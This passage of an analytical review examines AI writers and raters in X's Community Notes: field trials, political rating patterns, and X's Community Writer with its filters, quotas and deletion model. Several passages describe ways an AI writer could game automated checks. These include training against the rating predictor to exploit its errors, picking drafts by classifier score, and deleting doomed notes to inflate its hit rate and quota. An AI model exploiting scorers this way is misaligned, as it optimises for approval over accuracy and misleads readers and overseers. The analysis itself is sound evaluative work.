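| o3, using its own search | 94% / 90% | 92% / 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, using search | 60% / 62% | 49% / 36% |

About a quarter of the 634 human notes that raters had accepted failed a source check, with 68 citing irrelevant material and another 89 misrepresenting relevant material. Two experts sorted the 89 by cause into claims the source did not support, misreadings of the source and overly sweeping conclusions. Wu and colleagues inferred that raters had rewarded fluency over rigour.

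That inference goes beyond the data, because nobody measured how fluent the notes were. Raters may have accepted the faulty ones because they did not open the links, liked the conclusion, or already knew that the note was right. A direct test would show raters polished and clumsy versions of an accurate note and of an inaccurate one, then compare how much polish and accuracy each changed the ratings.

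A note can also fail the source check and still be true. Software picked one passage of a few hundred words from each linked page, based on its similarity to the post, and GPT-4.1 saw only that passage. If the supporting sentence was elsewhere on the page, the note could fail. Three graduate students endorsed 99 of 100 GPT-4.1 decisions about distortion, but they were reviewing its written reasoning, and agreeing with a plausible explanation is easier than reaching the same verdict independently.

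The table does support the more modest conclusion that agreement among raters was informative about sourcing, although raters still accepted many badly sourced notes. Notes they accepted passed both source checks 75% of the time, compared with 44% for notes they rejected. A separate source check would catch problems that raters miss, whatever the reason.

When o3 did its own search, 81% of its notes passed all three checks, compared with 39% of the human notes, but raters had already rejected half of the human notes. Among the accepted notes, the gap was 92% to 73%. Even this comparison favors the models, because they wrote from the same short passages that GPT-4.1 later used to check the notes, while a human writer could draw on the whole page. In a separate blind comparison of 100 pairs, three annotators preferred o3's notes 87% of the time, though half of those pairs also used rejected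 human notes.

Results also varied widely by model. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, did worse than human contributors on the accepted notes. o3 dates from April 2025, so its results probably understate what current models can do.

### AI feedback that argues with the writer

AI can also criticise a human draft. Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*, asked 893 Americans to write notes on partisan posts and then revise them after feedback from GPT-4. The feedback was randomly assigned to argue against the note, support it or rephrase it. Another 1,354 people, half Democrats and half Republicans, rated the notes before and after revision.

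Mohammadi and Yasseri report that argumentative feedback produced the largest gains. This holds only in an analysis that accounts for how much of the feedback each writer adopted, which they measured by how similar the revised note was to the feedback. Writers chose how much to adopt, and those who can absorb a counterargument may be better writers. Even in this analysis, the benefit of adopting an argument was not statistically distinguishable from that of adopting a neutral rephrasing.

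In the comparison between randomly assigned groups, however, argumentative feedback lowered the odds of a better result relative to neutral rephrasing, by about 47% as judged by Democratic raters and 28% as judged by Republican raters. Writers adopted less of the argumentative feedback, and ignoring it gained them nothing. Neutral feedback gave them an edited version of their note that they could copy.

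The instructions to GPT-4 may also have contributed. The prompt required it to argue against the writer's comment and hold "a consistent opposing stance", so it argued against correct notes as well as wrong ones. It had no web search and gave no links. A critic that objects only when it finds an error might do better. Whether writers were told the feedback came from a human expert or an AI made no significant difference to how much of it they adopted.

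The experiment is relevant to Li and colleagues' proposal to help raters by having models debate each other, though raters may use arguments differently from writers defending their own drafts. Still, the result suggests that an AI opponent can leave people worse off if they do not engage with it, or if it argues regardless of the truth.

### Models as raters

General-purpose models can predict the crowd's verdict fairly well without special training. On 1,000 health notes that Wu and colleagues had set aside, Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 76% accuracy across Helpful and Not Helpful notes and GPT-4.1 averaged 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. HealthJudge, a small medical model trained on past verdicts, reached 81%, up from 52% before that training. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025) used models to predict raters' reasons as well as their verdicts, and automatically refined the written definitions of those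 reasons.

A simulated rater that predicts the crowd well may still disagree with people about new kinds of notes. On posts that already had undecided notes, GPT-5.2 rated GitSearch's notes 3.22 out of 5 for helpfulness on average and summaries of the existing notes 3.13, an insignificant difference. But human evaluators preferred GitSearch's notes to the summaries in 81% of comparisons. Singh and colleagues had given GPT-5.2 a human-written note as a reference, which they think led it to give lower scores to notes that made the same point with different evidence.

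None of these studies checked separately how well simulated left-leaning and right-leaning raters matched real ones. The network behind Supernotes uses each rater's factor, but its AUC of 0.85 is an overall figure, so its predictions could be worse for one side. That would matter a great deal for bridging. For example, if the network overestimated how readily right-leaning raters accept a certain newspaper, it would give too high a score to every draft that cited it.

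### Why a predicted rating is not a new judgement

A network like the one in Supernotes computes its ratings from the text of the post and note and from people's ratings of earlier notes. Write x for the text, D for the past ratings and s for the simulated ratings. Then

P(note is true | x, D, s) = P(note is true | x, D)

The prediction s contains no information beyond what is in x and D. It is still a useful summary of how similar notes have fared, because nobody can draw every conclusion from x and D by hand. But a human rater can add information that is in neither, for example by opening the link or recognising that a photograph shows a different city.

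Simulating more jurors does not solve this. Suppose half of real raters would find a note helpful, but the network predicts that 65% would. A jury of ten will typically give a result within about 15 percentage points of 65%, and a jury of a thousand within about 1.5 points. Adding jurors reduces the random variation, but the results still center on 65% instead of 50%.

The network also does not receive the linked page or any image in the post. Two notes that differ only in a date will usually have very similar numerical representations, so the network will probably predict similar ratings for both, even if only one date is right. It can more easily learn which tones and topics raters like than whether a particular statement is true. A model that reads the sources, as GPT-4.1 did for Wu and colleagues, can add evidence from them.

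Simulated raters are still useful for sorting drafts, because human ratings are slow and scarce. Among the health notes that Wu and colleagues studied, the first note appeared a median of 10.4 hours after the post, and a first verdict took a median of another 7.2 hours. 87.9% of notes never received a verdict. A simulated jury can score a draft almost at once, even on a post that few volunteers visit. If people have time to rate only one of two drafts, a jury that picks the better one 76% of the time can help choose which one they rate. A simulated jury can also include both political sides every time, while real raters may come mostly from one side.

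Human raters can still reject a bad draft that the jury passes, but nobody finds out if the jury discards a good one. Simulated raters are therefore safer for choosing which drafts people see first than for discarding drafts. A system that discards drafts could send a random sample of the discarded ones to human raters to estimate how many good drafts it loses.

### Where the predictions should fail

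Predictions should be weakest on events unlike anything in the training data. De and colleagues tested their network on ratings made after its training data, so its predictions can remain accurate over ordinary periods of time. But that test averages over many notes and could hide poor predictions about a new war or epidemic, which could divide people in ways not seen in past ratings.

The network's predictions can also become outdated when opinions change, because it represents each rater by numbers estimated from earlier behaviour. If a party reversed its position on tariffs, for example, the network would keep predicting the old reactions until it received enough new ratings, and it would receive none if simulated raters had already replaced people.

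The third weakness is text optimised against the predictor. Suppose a post has 100 drafts that all deserve a score of 0.20. If the network's errors follow a normal distribution, an average error of 0.09 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.11. If the errors are also independent, the network would on average overrate the top-scoring draft by about 2.5 standard deviations, giving it a score of 0.48, well above X's threshold. The real inflation is smaller because drafts on one post share much of their error. Training a writer directly against the network would be riskier, because the writer could learn the network's mistakes instead of finding them by chance.

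### What recruited judges leave out

A note's success on X also depends on what Li and Bakker call "platform dynamics absent from controlled offline settings". In the Supernotes experiment, paid participants had to rate every note they saw. On X, volunteers choose which notes to rate, and those who rate a divisive note may have stronger views than a recruited panel. Laboratory notes also get equal attention, while a late note on X may get few ratings however good it is.

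In the experiments on Supernotes and MUSE, judges were not told who or what had written each text, whereas X labels notes from AI writers. Zhou and colleagues tested the effect of such labels on 988 Americans. Telling participants whether a person or an AI had written a correction did not significantly change how much they trusted it. The label made weaker corrections less effective at changing beliefs, but MUSE's corrections and the high-scoring human notes worked about equally well with or without it.

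These participants each judged a single correction, and Supernotes participants typically finished their twelve posts in about 25 minutes. Regular raters on X may see hundreds of notes from the same AI writer. They might learn to spot its typical mistakes, or come to trust it and stop opening its links.

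## A field trial of one AI writer on X

Li and Bakker, two researchers at MIT, built an AI writer, connected it to X and let the programme's regular raters judge its notes. Between 1 November 2025 and 31 January 2026, the AI writer published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. Human contributors wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts, and 42,521 raters gave the AI and human notes a total of 108,169 ratings. The AI notes got better ratings on average than the human notes, but X showed a smaller share of the AI notes.

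### How the writer worked

For each post that X supplied, the program collected the text, the date, any quoted post, and the images or video thumbnails. xAI's Grok-4-fast model then searched the web and X for evidence. The prompt included instructions to read the replies for signs that people took the post as a joke, and to look for left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning sources.

GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, read this research and either wrote a note, decided that the post needed none, or decided that the evidence was too thin. Its prompt instructions were to lean towards no note when unsure and to write notes that people with different viewpoints would find helpful, so it was aiming for raters' approval from the start. Each note had to stay under 280 characters and cite at least one link from the research. The program then checked the length and links and ran the draft through an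 X classifier that predicts whether a note addresses the post's claim without adding opinion.

Stronger models have appeared since the trial. Miller and colleagues report that by June 2026 X's own AI writer was using Grok 4.20 and a Grok model trained specially for notes. A writer built on today's models would probably do better research than the one in the trial, but its ratings might show the same political pattern.

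### Why the raw outcomes mislead

Of the AI notes, 13.07% reached Helpful status, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. This gap does not by itself show that the human notes were better, because the two kinds of note did not have an equal opportunity to earn that status.

A human contributor can write a note as soon as they see a misleading post, but the AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged it. The wait can be long. Miller and colleagues found that in June 2026, the median post in the smallest of X's feeds for AI writers was about ten hours old. In the trial, 814 posts received both kinds of note, and 66% of the human notes on those posts came before the AI note. Late notes reach fewer raters. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and this lowered the AI notes' bridging scores. About 30% of the AI notes never got ten ratings,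 roughly the minimum for Helpful status, compared with 14% of the human notes.

Li and Bakker tested this explanation by comparing AI and human notes written within an hour of each other on the same post. These notes had nearly equal numbers of ratings (medians of 54 and 57, respectively), and the gap in how often they reached Helpful status almost disappeared (21.6% of AI notes and 22.8% of human notes did). Only 190 AI notes had such a match, so the test could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

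They also dropped notes with few ratings. Among notes with at least ten ratings, the AI notes were still behind, at 18.7% against 20.9%. Among those with at least thirty, the AI notes were slightly ahead, at 27.9% against 27.0%. This check is less convincing because notes that X displays go on to collect more ratings, so selecting heavily rated notes partly selects notes that have already succeeded. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), which refitted the bridging model to 213 million ratings, makes the same point about comparisons that adjust for rating counts.

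Lateness probably explains most of the AI notes' lower rate of Helpful status, but neither check showed that they reached it reliably more often than human notes. Of the AI notes, 1.1% ended with Not Helpful status, compared with 4.1% of human notes, and the difference was similar among notes written within an hour of each other.

The human notes were also a demanding comparison, since their 18% rate is well above the platform's usual rate of about 11%. The AI writer's 13% was higher than the rates of 85% of individual human writers, and of 78% of those with at least thirty notes. That ranking somewhat favors the AI writer, because it worked only on posts that users had already flagged and its notes were more likely to attract raters.

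### Comparing individual ratings

One way around the exposure problem is to ignore a note's final status and analyse each rating separately. Li and Bakker put ratings on the same scale from 0 to 1 as X's algorithm and fitted this model:

rating = 0.785 + 0.104 × AI − 0.015f − 0.175f² − 0.087 × AI × f − 0.190 × AI × f² + note effect + rater effect

The variable AI is 1 for an AI note and 0 for a human one, and f is the rater factor (negative on the left, positive on the right). The note effect accounts for some notes being better than others, and the rater effect for some raters being more generous. A late note with eight ratings contributes less data than one with eighty, but the model applies no penalty for lateness.

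The AI advantage is 0.104 at the centre of the scale, where f is zero. On their project page, Li and Bakker interpret this as a ten-percentage-point rise in the chance that a centrist rates a note helpful. Strictly, 0.104 is the rise in the average rating, but the two are nearly the same because so few raters chose "somewhat helpful".

The advantage at the centre is fairly robust. It ranges from 0.066 to 0.104 across the paper's versions of the model, and is 0.096 on the 814 posts that had both kinds of note. The AI notes were longer (36 words on average, against 27) and had more links, but adjusting for length, links, reading difficulty and tone only lowered the advantage to 0.088, so those features account for little of it.

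### Comparing notes through the same raters

The second remedy equalises exposure. For each post, Li and Bakker kept only the ratings from people who had rated every note on it, and recalculated the bridging scores. This left 13,721 ratings of 1,674 notes on 663 posts. The average score was 0.21 for AI notes and 0.18 for human notes. After allowing for differences between posts, the gap was 0.019, small but statistically significant.

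In the recalculated data, 2.40% of the AI notes and 1.89% of the human notes reached Helpful status, a difference that was not significant. Both rates were low because the restriction left about eight ratings per note, too few for most notes to qualify however good they were. The comparison is therefore informative about scores but provides almost no evidence about which notes X would show.

Li and Bakker found that people who rated every note on a post were similar to other raters in how generously they rated and in political leaning. The posts whose notes they rated also covered a similar mix of topics. These people could still differ from other raters in patience or in how carefully they read.

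The most direct comparison uses raters who judged both an AI note and a human note on the same post. In 71% of these 21,978 comparisons, the rater gave both notes the same rating. When the ratings differed, the rater preferred the AI note 54.4% of the time, so the AI note did better in about 16% of all comparisons and the human note in about 13%.

The margin is much smaller than in the Supernotes experiment, where participants preferred the AI text 75% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the systems differed and Supernotes participants chose between two texts, while raters on X judge each note separately. Still, most people who saw both notes in the trial found them equally helpful.

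The result also depends on how one weights posts. On X's own scores, which still include the effect of lateness, the AI note scored higher than the human note in 52.3% of pairs. But a post with one AI note and five human notes supplies five pairs, so it counts five times. When Li and Bakker weighted every post equally, the AI note scored higher only 46.4% of the time, with a confidence interval of 42.8% to 50.1%. On a typical post, then, the AI note was no more likely than a human note to have the higher official score, and perhaps slightly less likely.

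### Did the advantage hold across the political spectrum?

*Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?*, the version presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports as its main finding that AI notes got better ratings from people with different political leanings. The raw averages support this, but in the paper's own models the advantage appears very small among right-leaning raters.

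The table compares the two. Li and Bakker counted raters with factors between −0.15 and 0.15 as neutral. The last column comes from a version of their model that groups raters as left-leaning, neutral or right-leaning instead of using their exact factors. The column's figures for left-leaning and right-leaning raters are sums of the published coefficients, such as 0.098 − 0.086 = 0.012 for the right.

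| Raters | AI notes: average share of "helpful" ratings | Human notes: average share of "helpful" ratings | Raw gap | AI advantage in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 79.6% | 68.1% | 11 points | 0.095 |
| Neutral | 89.6% | 76.8% | 13 points | 0.098 |
| Right-leaning | 73.1% | 67.5% | 6 points | 0.012 |

The advantage of 0.012, about one percentage point, is hard to distinguish from zero given the standard errors of the coefficients it is based on.

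The two methods give different results partly because they weight the data differently. The raw averages count every note equally, whether three right-leaning people rated it or three hundred, with no adjustment for how generously each person rates. The model makes that adjustment and gives heavily rated notes more weight when estimating how the groups differ. It is the better guide to how a given right-leaning rater would respond to the two kinds of note. Both methods show the smallest advantage among right-leaning raters.

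The model with exact rater factors shows where the advantage runs out. Subtracting the prediction for a human note from the prediction for an AI note gives

AI advantage = 0.104 − 0.087f − 0.190f²

The following values are calculations from this fit. Li and Bakker did not report them as separate findings.

| Rater factor | Predicted rating, human note | Predicted rating, AI note | AI advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
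| −0.8 (strongly left-leaning) | 0.69 | 0.74 | +0.05 |
| −0.4 | 0.76 | 0.87 | +0.11 |
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.89 | +0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| 0.8 (strongly right-leaning) | 0.66 | 0.57 | −0.09 |

The advantage peaks slightly left of centre and reaches zero near f = 0.55 on the right and about f = −1.0 on the left. To the right of 0.55, the model predicts that raters prefer human notes. The paper's two alternative models with exact factors put the right-hand crossing closer to the centre, at about 0.38 and 0.42.

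We can have little confidence in the exact crossing point. A quadratic curve has to bend smoothly in one direction, so the many ratings near the middle influence its shape at the ends, where there may be few. But the model with three groups, which does not assume a curve, also finds almost no advantage on the right, so there is good evidence that the advantage fades there. A reversal among strong partisans is plausible but less certain. Li and Bakker could check it by directly reporting the ratings from people beyond 0.55.

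### What the pattern means for bridging

A note's factor in the bridging score formula determines how much its ratings change with the rater's viewpoint. The coefficient of −0.087 therefore implies that the AI notes' factors were, on average, about 0.09 further left than those of the human notes. A shift of this size would seldom push a note outside the range that X's main scorer accepts.

The effect on the score matters more. For two opponents at the same distance f from the centre, one on each side, the left–right tilt cancels out and the average AI advantage is 0.104 − 0.190f². This advantage is 0.07 for a pair at ±0.4, zero at about ±0.74, and slightly negative at ±0.8. According to the fit, this writer was better than people at winning agreement between moderate opponents, but no better between strong ones.

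How much the AI advantage helps in practice depends on who rates the notes. Andreou and Sirivianos found that raters with at least fifty ratings form two separate camps on the left–right axis, and that the busiest 10% of raters cast 62% of all ratings. Many ratings therefore probably come from people some way from the centre, where the AI advantage is smaller. They refitted the model themselves to estimate the factors, so the 0.55 crossing cannot be placed on their scale.

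Andreou and Sirivianos also found evidence of a second axis of disagreement, which complicates the earlier case for using only one. Adding a second factor to the model reduced its error on unseen ratings by 6%, while adding a third made almost no further difference. Notes about COVID and Ukraine stood out most on the second axis, which they interpret as trust in institutions. They based this interpretation on the notes' topics and had no direct measure of trust.

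This second axis matters for which notes X shows. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X showed 72% of those that divided raters least on the second axis and 12% of those that divided them most. Some of the most divisive notes may simply have been worse. But a note can be acceptable to left and right and still split people over whether to believe official sources. Li and Bakker's AI writer relied more on mainstream news outlets than the human writers did, so its notes could plausibly have divided raters in this way. The trial could not detect such a division because it measured raters' viewpoints only on X's single axis.

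### The reasons raters gave

Raters can select tags to explain their ratings. They tagged AI notes as having good sources more often than human notes, and as biased less often. However, "note not needed" was more common among complaints about AI notes (36.6%, against 25.7% for human notes), often on posts that were jokes or opinions.

The prompt had told GPT-5-mini to skip satire and opinion, so these complaints suggest it struggled to apply the rule. Finding a false statement takes research, but deciding whether anyone needs a correction means guessing how other people will read the post. Li, De and colleagues had expected people to do this better than AI.

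The difference in complaints is easy to overstate. AI notes drew fewer "not helpful" ratings overall, so these complaints were a larger share of a smaller total. The tag is also ambiguous. Raters can use it to object to an accurate note on a post they like, or because they have already read a human note and think a second one adds nothing. AI notes usually came second, so their lateness may explain some of the complaints.

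The AI writer also failed to write notes for some posts that needed them. Among the posts it judged to need no note, 39% later received one from a human contributor, and 8% received a human note that reached Helpful status, meaning that raters who usually disagree accepted it. Among posts it skipped for lack of evidence, the figures were 45% and 12%.

The trial compares AI and human notes only on posts where the AI writer judged that it had a good case. This favours the AI writer, because people get no credit for their notes on the posts it skipped. Li and Bakker ran one check using only posts with both kinds of note, but this does not remove the advantage, because the AI writer had still chosen to write on all of those posts.

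### Where the writer did well

Li and Bakker also fitted the model of individual ratings separately for each topic. The AI advantage was largest on health and medicine, at 0.170, followed by conspiracy theories and pseudoscience at 0.145. It was 0.113 on politics and elections, 0.074 on international conflicts and 0.031 on AI-generated content, where it was not distinguishable from zero. The advantage was larger on text-only posts (0.127) than on posts with video (0.086).

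They reasonably suggest that the AI writer did best where authoritative sources are plentiful, but the ranking of topics is uncertain. The estimate for health has a standard error of 0.050, and the estimate falls to 0.117 on posts with both kinds of note, where the error is too large to rule out zero. The estimate for politics is based on more data and changes less, to 0.095. These figures all describe raters at the centre of the scale, so the AI's advantage on political posts does not show that strong partisans accepted its corrections.

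The writer did poorly on AI-generated content because it had no tool for detecting synthetic images or finding where a picture had appeared before. Human contributors later wrote notes for 73% of the AI-generated posts it skipped for lack of evidence, compared with 94% of the sports posts and 33% of the political posts it skipped for the same reason. Li and Bakker propose adding reverse image search and SynthID, Google's system for marking AI-generated material. These tools could improve results on pictures, but they would not help the writer judge what counts as a joke.

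### Labels, volunteers and accuracy

Every AI note carried a visible label. According to Miller and colleagues, purple text on the rating form tells raters that AI generated the note, so their ratings reflect the label as well as the note itself. Labels made little difference for good corrections in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But if right-leaning raters on X distrusted the label more, that could explain part of the political pattern, as could the notes' sources or wording. X could separate the label's effect from the others by hiding the label from a random half of raters.

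Volunteers chose which notes to rate, so raters were not randomly assigned to AI and human notes. The model adjusts for each rater's generosity and political factor, but it cannot adjust for interest in the subject or how carefully someone checked the links. Comparing ratings by the same person avoids much of this problem and shows the smaller advantage.

Li and Bakker measured only helpfulness, and nobody independently checked whether the notes were true. An AI writer can have a good record with raters and still make serious errors. Zesty Walnut Grackle, a different AI writer that the Columbia Journalism Review described as one of the programme's top contributors, wrote the false draft about the Boston protest.

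## X's own AI writer and its filters

X's Community Notes team built and runs an AI writer called the Community Writer. In June 2026 it submitted notes on about 1,400 posts a day, while the writer in the MIT trial published about eighteen notes a day. The Community Writer uses the same public interface as outside developers' programs and must follow the same rules. Miller and colleagues describe how it works and what it achieved, and X has released the code.

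### Earning the right to publish

An AI writer needs its own X account, with a verified email address and phone number. At first it can write only test notes, which raters never see. X then examines the AI writer's 50 most recent notes. At least 95% must have links that open, and a classifier must find no harassment or abuse in at least 98%.

The last test uses ClaimOpinion, the classifier that screened drafts from Li and Bakker's writer for relevance and opinion. X trained this small language model on past rating tags and note outcomes. At least 30% of a new writer's notes must score above the 20th percentile of past Helpful notes, and at most 30% may score below the 5th percentile. A writer can so pass with 70% of its notes scoring no higher than the 20th percentile.

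None of these tests checks whether a note is true. The link test confirms that a page exists, but the page may not support the note. X's *Evaluate Community Notes* documents a function that gives developers a draft's ClaimOpinion score before they submit it, so a program can write several drafts and keep the one that scores best.

Only five of the 65 accounts that started failed the tests, all on ClaimOpinion. Another thirteen never wrote the 50 notes, and fifteen passed but never published anything. The other 32 published notes, and 19 of those accounts were still active.

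### Feeds and quotas

X gives AI writers posts through four feeds, sorted by how strongly users have signalled that a post is misleading.

| Feed | What puts a post in it | Posts per day | Median age of posts | Coverage of posts with a Helpful human note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Several requests, strongest demand | 428 | 10.1 hours | 24% |
| Large | Several requests | 2,308 | 10.0 hours | 53% |
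| XL | One request | 6,489 | 8.8 hours | 70% |
| XXL | One indirect sign of doubt | 24,389 | 3.1 hours | 73% |

A user who asks Grok under a post whether it is true might be indirectly expressing doubt. Posts appear first in the XXL feed, a tenth of them within nine minutes. They reach the smaller feeds as requests accumulate. X gives more weight to requests from users whose earlier requests led to good notes.

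A new writer gets only the Small feed. Its posts are the likeliest to need a note, but most are so old that much of their spread is already over. To use the Large and XL feeds, a writer must have written at least 100 notes, with no more than 10% rated Not Helpful and a hit rate of at least 5%. X defines the hit rate as

hit rate = (Helpful − Not Helpful) / (Helpful + Not Helpful + Needs More Ratings)

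The XXL feed also requires at least 100 more Helpful notes than Not Helpful ones over the past 90 days.

The hit rate also determines how many notes a writer may submit each day. X calculates it over the last 100 notes and over the last 14 days, and uses the higher result. The 14-day version leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers don't lose quota for working on posts few people see.

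| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

Between these points the limit rises linearly. X also caps it at five times the writer's recent daily average, to prevent surges. New writers start at ten notes a day. A writer's limit drops to two a day if raters rejected eight of its last ten notes that got a verdict.

Notes rated Not Helpful sharply reduce a writer's daily limit under this formula. Suppose that, of a writer's last 100 notes, 14 are Helpful, 4 are Not Helpful and 82 are undecided. The hit rate is 10%, which allows 50 notes a day. If the writer had held back the four Not Helpful notes, its hit rate would have been 14.6% and its limit 187 notes a day.

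Human contributors would do badly under the rules for AI writers. Of their notes with a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% are Helpful and 9.0% are Not Helpful. The hit rate is the first figure minus the second, or 1.4%. An AI writer with that hit rate could write about five notes a day.

The quota protects raters from large numbers of poor notes, but it also penalises writers who choose subjects on which raters rarely agree. Mahadevan, in *Watching a bot attempt to fact-check*, describes an AI writer built to address political misinformation and expects its narrow focus to give it a low helpfulness rating. A low hit rate would limit it to a few notes a day, even if they were accurate.

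The limit applies to each account, and an operator can have several. The Community Writer's 1,400 posts a day exceeded one account's maximum of 500. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, counted six accounts running it in September. If six accounts had shared June's output equally, each would have needed a hit rate of about 16%.

### Choosing posts and writing drafts

The Community Writer first selects which posts to try to write notes for. A small neural network, the Notable Post Model, predicts whether a post will get a Helpful note from anyone. Its inputs include the post's text, language, age and engagement, and the author's following and past record with Community Notes. X does not apply the model to the Small feed. In the other feeds, the model lets through 86% of posts in Large, 54% in XL and 17% in XXL.

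This filter excludes some posts that deserve notes. The XXL feed contained 73.4% of the posts on which a human note reached Helpful status, but filtering reduced that share to 55.8%, removing about a quarter of them. Some of those posts are considered again when they move into a smaller feed, where the filter is more lenient.

The model also drops posts with so few viewers that a note would never get ten ratings. This sensibly saves raters' time, but it leaves out many of the obscure claims that Li and colleagues hoped AI writers would correct.

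The way X trains the Community Writer could reinforce its omissions. X labels each post in the training data by whether it got a Helpful note, so a post that nobody wrote a note for gets the same label as one whose note failed. If the model skips a certain kind of post, fewer of those posts will get notes, and later versions may learn to skip them too.

Two language models then research the remaining posts, starting with the newest in each queue. One is Grok 4.20, a general-purpose model that works from detailed instructions. The other, CN Grok, needs only a short prompt because X trained it further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. Both can search the web and X, and can decline to write a note. CN Grok also receives the sources that users most often suggested when requesting a note.

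Each model writes up to three candidate notes, and ClaimOpinion picks the best of each set. If both selected notes pass the later checks, X submits CN Grok's note. On a random 10% of posts, X may also submit Grok 4.20's note.

Outside developers have the same interface as X's engineers but lack some of their resources. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that state and local government websites often block automated visitors. Election officials sometimes post explanations on X instead, but DiResta's program can read those only with paid access to X's data or Grok. X's engineers have both for free. X also bars developers from using its interface or content to train foundation or frontier models, which probably makes CN Grok hard to copy.

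### The rejectors

Before X submits a draft, other models check whether to discard it. One of them, the Helpfulness Rejector, is a Grok model further trained to predict whether a note will reach Helpful status on a particular post. The program runs it five times on each draft and applies a stricter threshold on the larger feeds, where fewer users have asked for a note.

The Recent Context Rejector compares the draft with 200 of the Community Writer's own recent notes. Half reached Helpful status, and the other half were failures that raters had rejected or the program had deleted. The Rejector's instructions are to discard a draft only if it repeats a specific mistake from the failures. This lets the system adjust within hours when raters turn against a certain kind of note, without retraining any model.

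The Screenshot Rejector, which runs only on posts with pictures or video, comes closest of all the filters to checking facts. It examines screenshots of the post and of the full pages that the draft cites. If a draft claims that a photograph is old, the cited page has to show the same photograph in its original setting. This check might have stopped the false draft about the Boston protest, because no page from 2017 could have contained a clip filmed in 2025.

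A draft that fails the Screenshot Rejector gets three more tries and must pass all of them. If each try passes the draft with probability p, independently of the others, its overall chance is

p + (1 − p) × p³

A draft with a 90% chance of passing on each try passes overall 97% of the time, while one with a 50% chance passes 56% of the time. The extra tries therefore help good drafts that occasionally fail by chance and do little for doubtful ones. They cannot correct a mistake that the model makes every time it is given the same screenshots.

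The Community Writer can also return to a post. If it first handled the post within 45 minutes of publication, it may try again later, when users may have suggested sources. If it has published a note that is not yet Helpful, it drafts a new version after one hour and again after three. A Revision Rejector blocks new versions that don't differ meaningfully from the first. In June, it blocked nearly all new versions. The Community Writer drafted revisions on 35,993 posts that month and submitted them on 1,363.

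### Live ratings and deletion

After submission, the Deletion Model checks each note's ratings every 60 seconds and deletes notes that are unlikely to reach Helpful status. It normally waits for five ratings but can act on three or four if its confidence is high enough. The model is a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula that calculates a probability from the counts of each type of rating and of the reasons raters gave.

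X supplies those counts separately for raters with negative, neutral and positive rater factors. X's developer page *Search for Community Notes Written* lists the same breakdown. Other AI writers can also see it if their record qualifies them for the XXL feed. A qualified writer can thus learn almost immediately whether left-leaning or right-leaning raters dislike a note, and why, whereas X releases its public data on notes' status only after 48 hours.

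The grouping makes early deletion more reasonable, because rejections from both sides are a bad sign for a note, while three from one side are only weak evidence. But three people are still a very small sample. If 70% of all raters would find a note helpful and they arrive in random order, there is about a 3% chance that none of the first three do. Early raters may also be unrepresentative, for instance because the post's author has asked followers to vote.

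Deleting bad notes also helps a writer's quota. A deleted note still counts towards the total, but raters can no longer reject it, so it lowers the hit rate less than a rejected note would. In the earlier example, deleting the four bad notes in time would raise the hit rate from 10% to 14% and the daily limit from 50 notes to 170.

### How much reaches raters

Miller and colleagues froze the system's code, models and feeds from 2 to 29 June 2026 and counted how many posts got through each stage.

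| Source of posts | Posts with a draft | Posts with a submitted note | Posts with a Helpful note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small feed | 6,938 | 1,969 | 206 |
| Large feed | 41,922 | 12,496 | 988 |
| XL feed | 69,857 | 14,124 | 1,361 |
| XXL feed | 76,787 | 8,981 | 946 |
| Second attempts | 8,353 | 1,117 | 58 |
| Revisions | 35,993 | 1,363 | 78 |
| Sum | 239,850 | 40,050 | 3,637 |

Raters could judge notes on about one in six of the posts for which the program had a draft. Models discarded all the drafts for the rest. The totals behind this figure count some posts more than once, because a post can pass through several feeds and the revisions concern posts that already had a note. Without revisions, 19% of posts with a draft had a note submitted. The share of individual drafts that reached raters was even lower, since the two models could write up to six for one post.

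The filters are strictest where users have shown the least demand. On the Large feed, 30% of posts with a draft had a note submitted, compared with 12% on the XXL feed. As a result, submitted notes succeeded at similar rates across the four feeds, between 8% and 11%.

### What people still decide

Community Notes began with the promise that users would control which notes appear, and Li and colleagues kept that principle when they proposed AI writers. Miller and colleagues argue that it still holds because ratings are "the sole mechanism that allows notes to show broadly on X". That is correct in that no model can publish a note by itself. Raters also don't approve every note the models submit: 91% of the posts on which the Community Writer submitted a note did not end up with a Helpful one, although some of those notes failed because few people rated them or because the Deletion Model acted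 first.

But raters cannot approve a good draft that a model has already discarded. Leaving revisions aside, the filters stopped every draft on about 165,000 posts in four weeks. If 2% of those posts had a draft that raters would have accepted, the filters blocked about 3,300 Helpful notes, nearly as many as the Community Writer produced. Miller and colleagues do not estimate the true share, which could be much lower or higher.

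X argues that filtering is needed because raters are volunteers with limited time, and the June figures support this. The Community Writer's submissions made up 41% of all proposed notes, which implies a total of roughly 100,000. Submitting one more note on each of those 165,000 posts would have more than doubled the number of notes to rate, and giving each extra note ten ratings would have required 1.65 million ratings. Many good notes already fail for lack of ratings, so submitting all the extra notes would probably have led to fewer Helpful notes.

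Miller and colleagues also argue that the community guides the filters, because X trained several of them on past ratings. This makes the filters represent raters' tastes better than rules written by X's staff would, but their predictions from past ratings are still not new judgements.

The Community Writer applies one company's models to two-fifths of all proposed notes, so a mistake in one filter can keep a whole class of corrections from raters. Human writers also discard ideas before anyone else sees them, and nobody thinks this weakens the community's control, but thousands of volunteers don't all overlook the same things.

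X could measure the loss by sending raters a random sample of the discarded drafts. On June's figures, sending one draft for 1% of those 165,000 posts would add about 1,650 notes and increase the program's submissions by only 4%.

### The results

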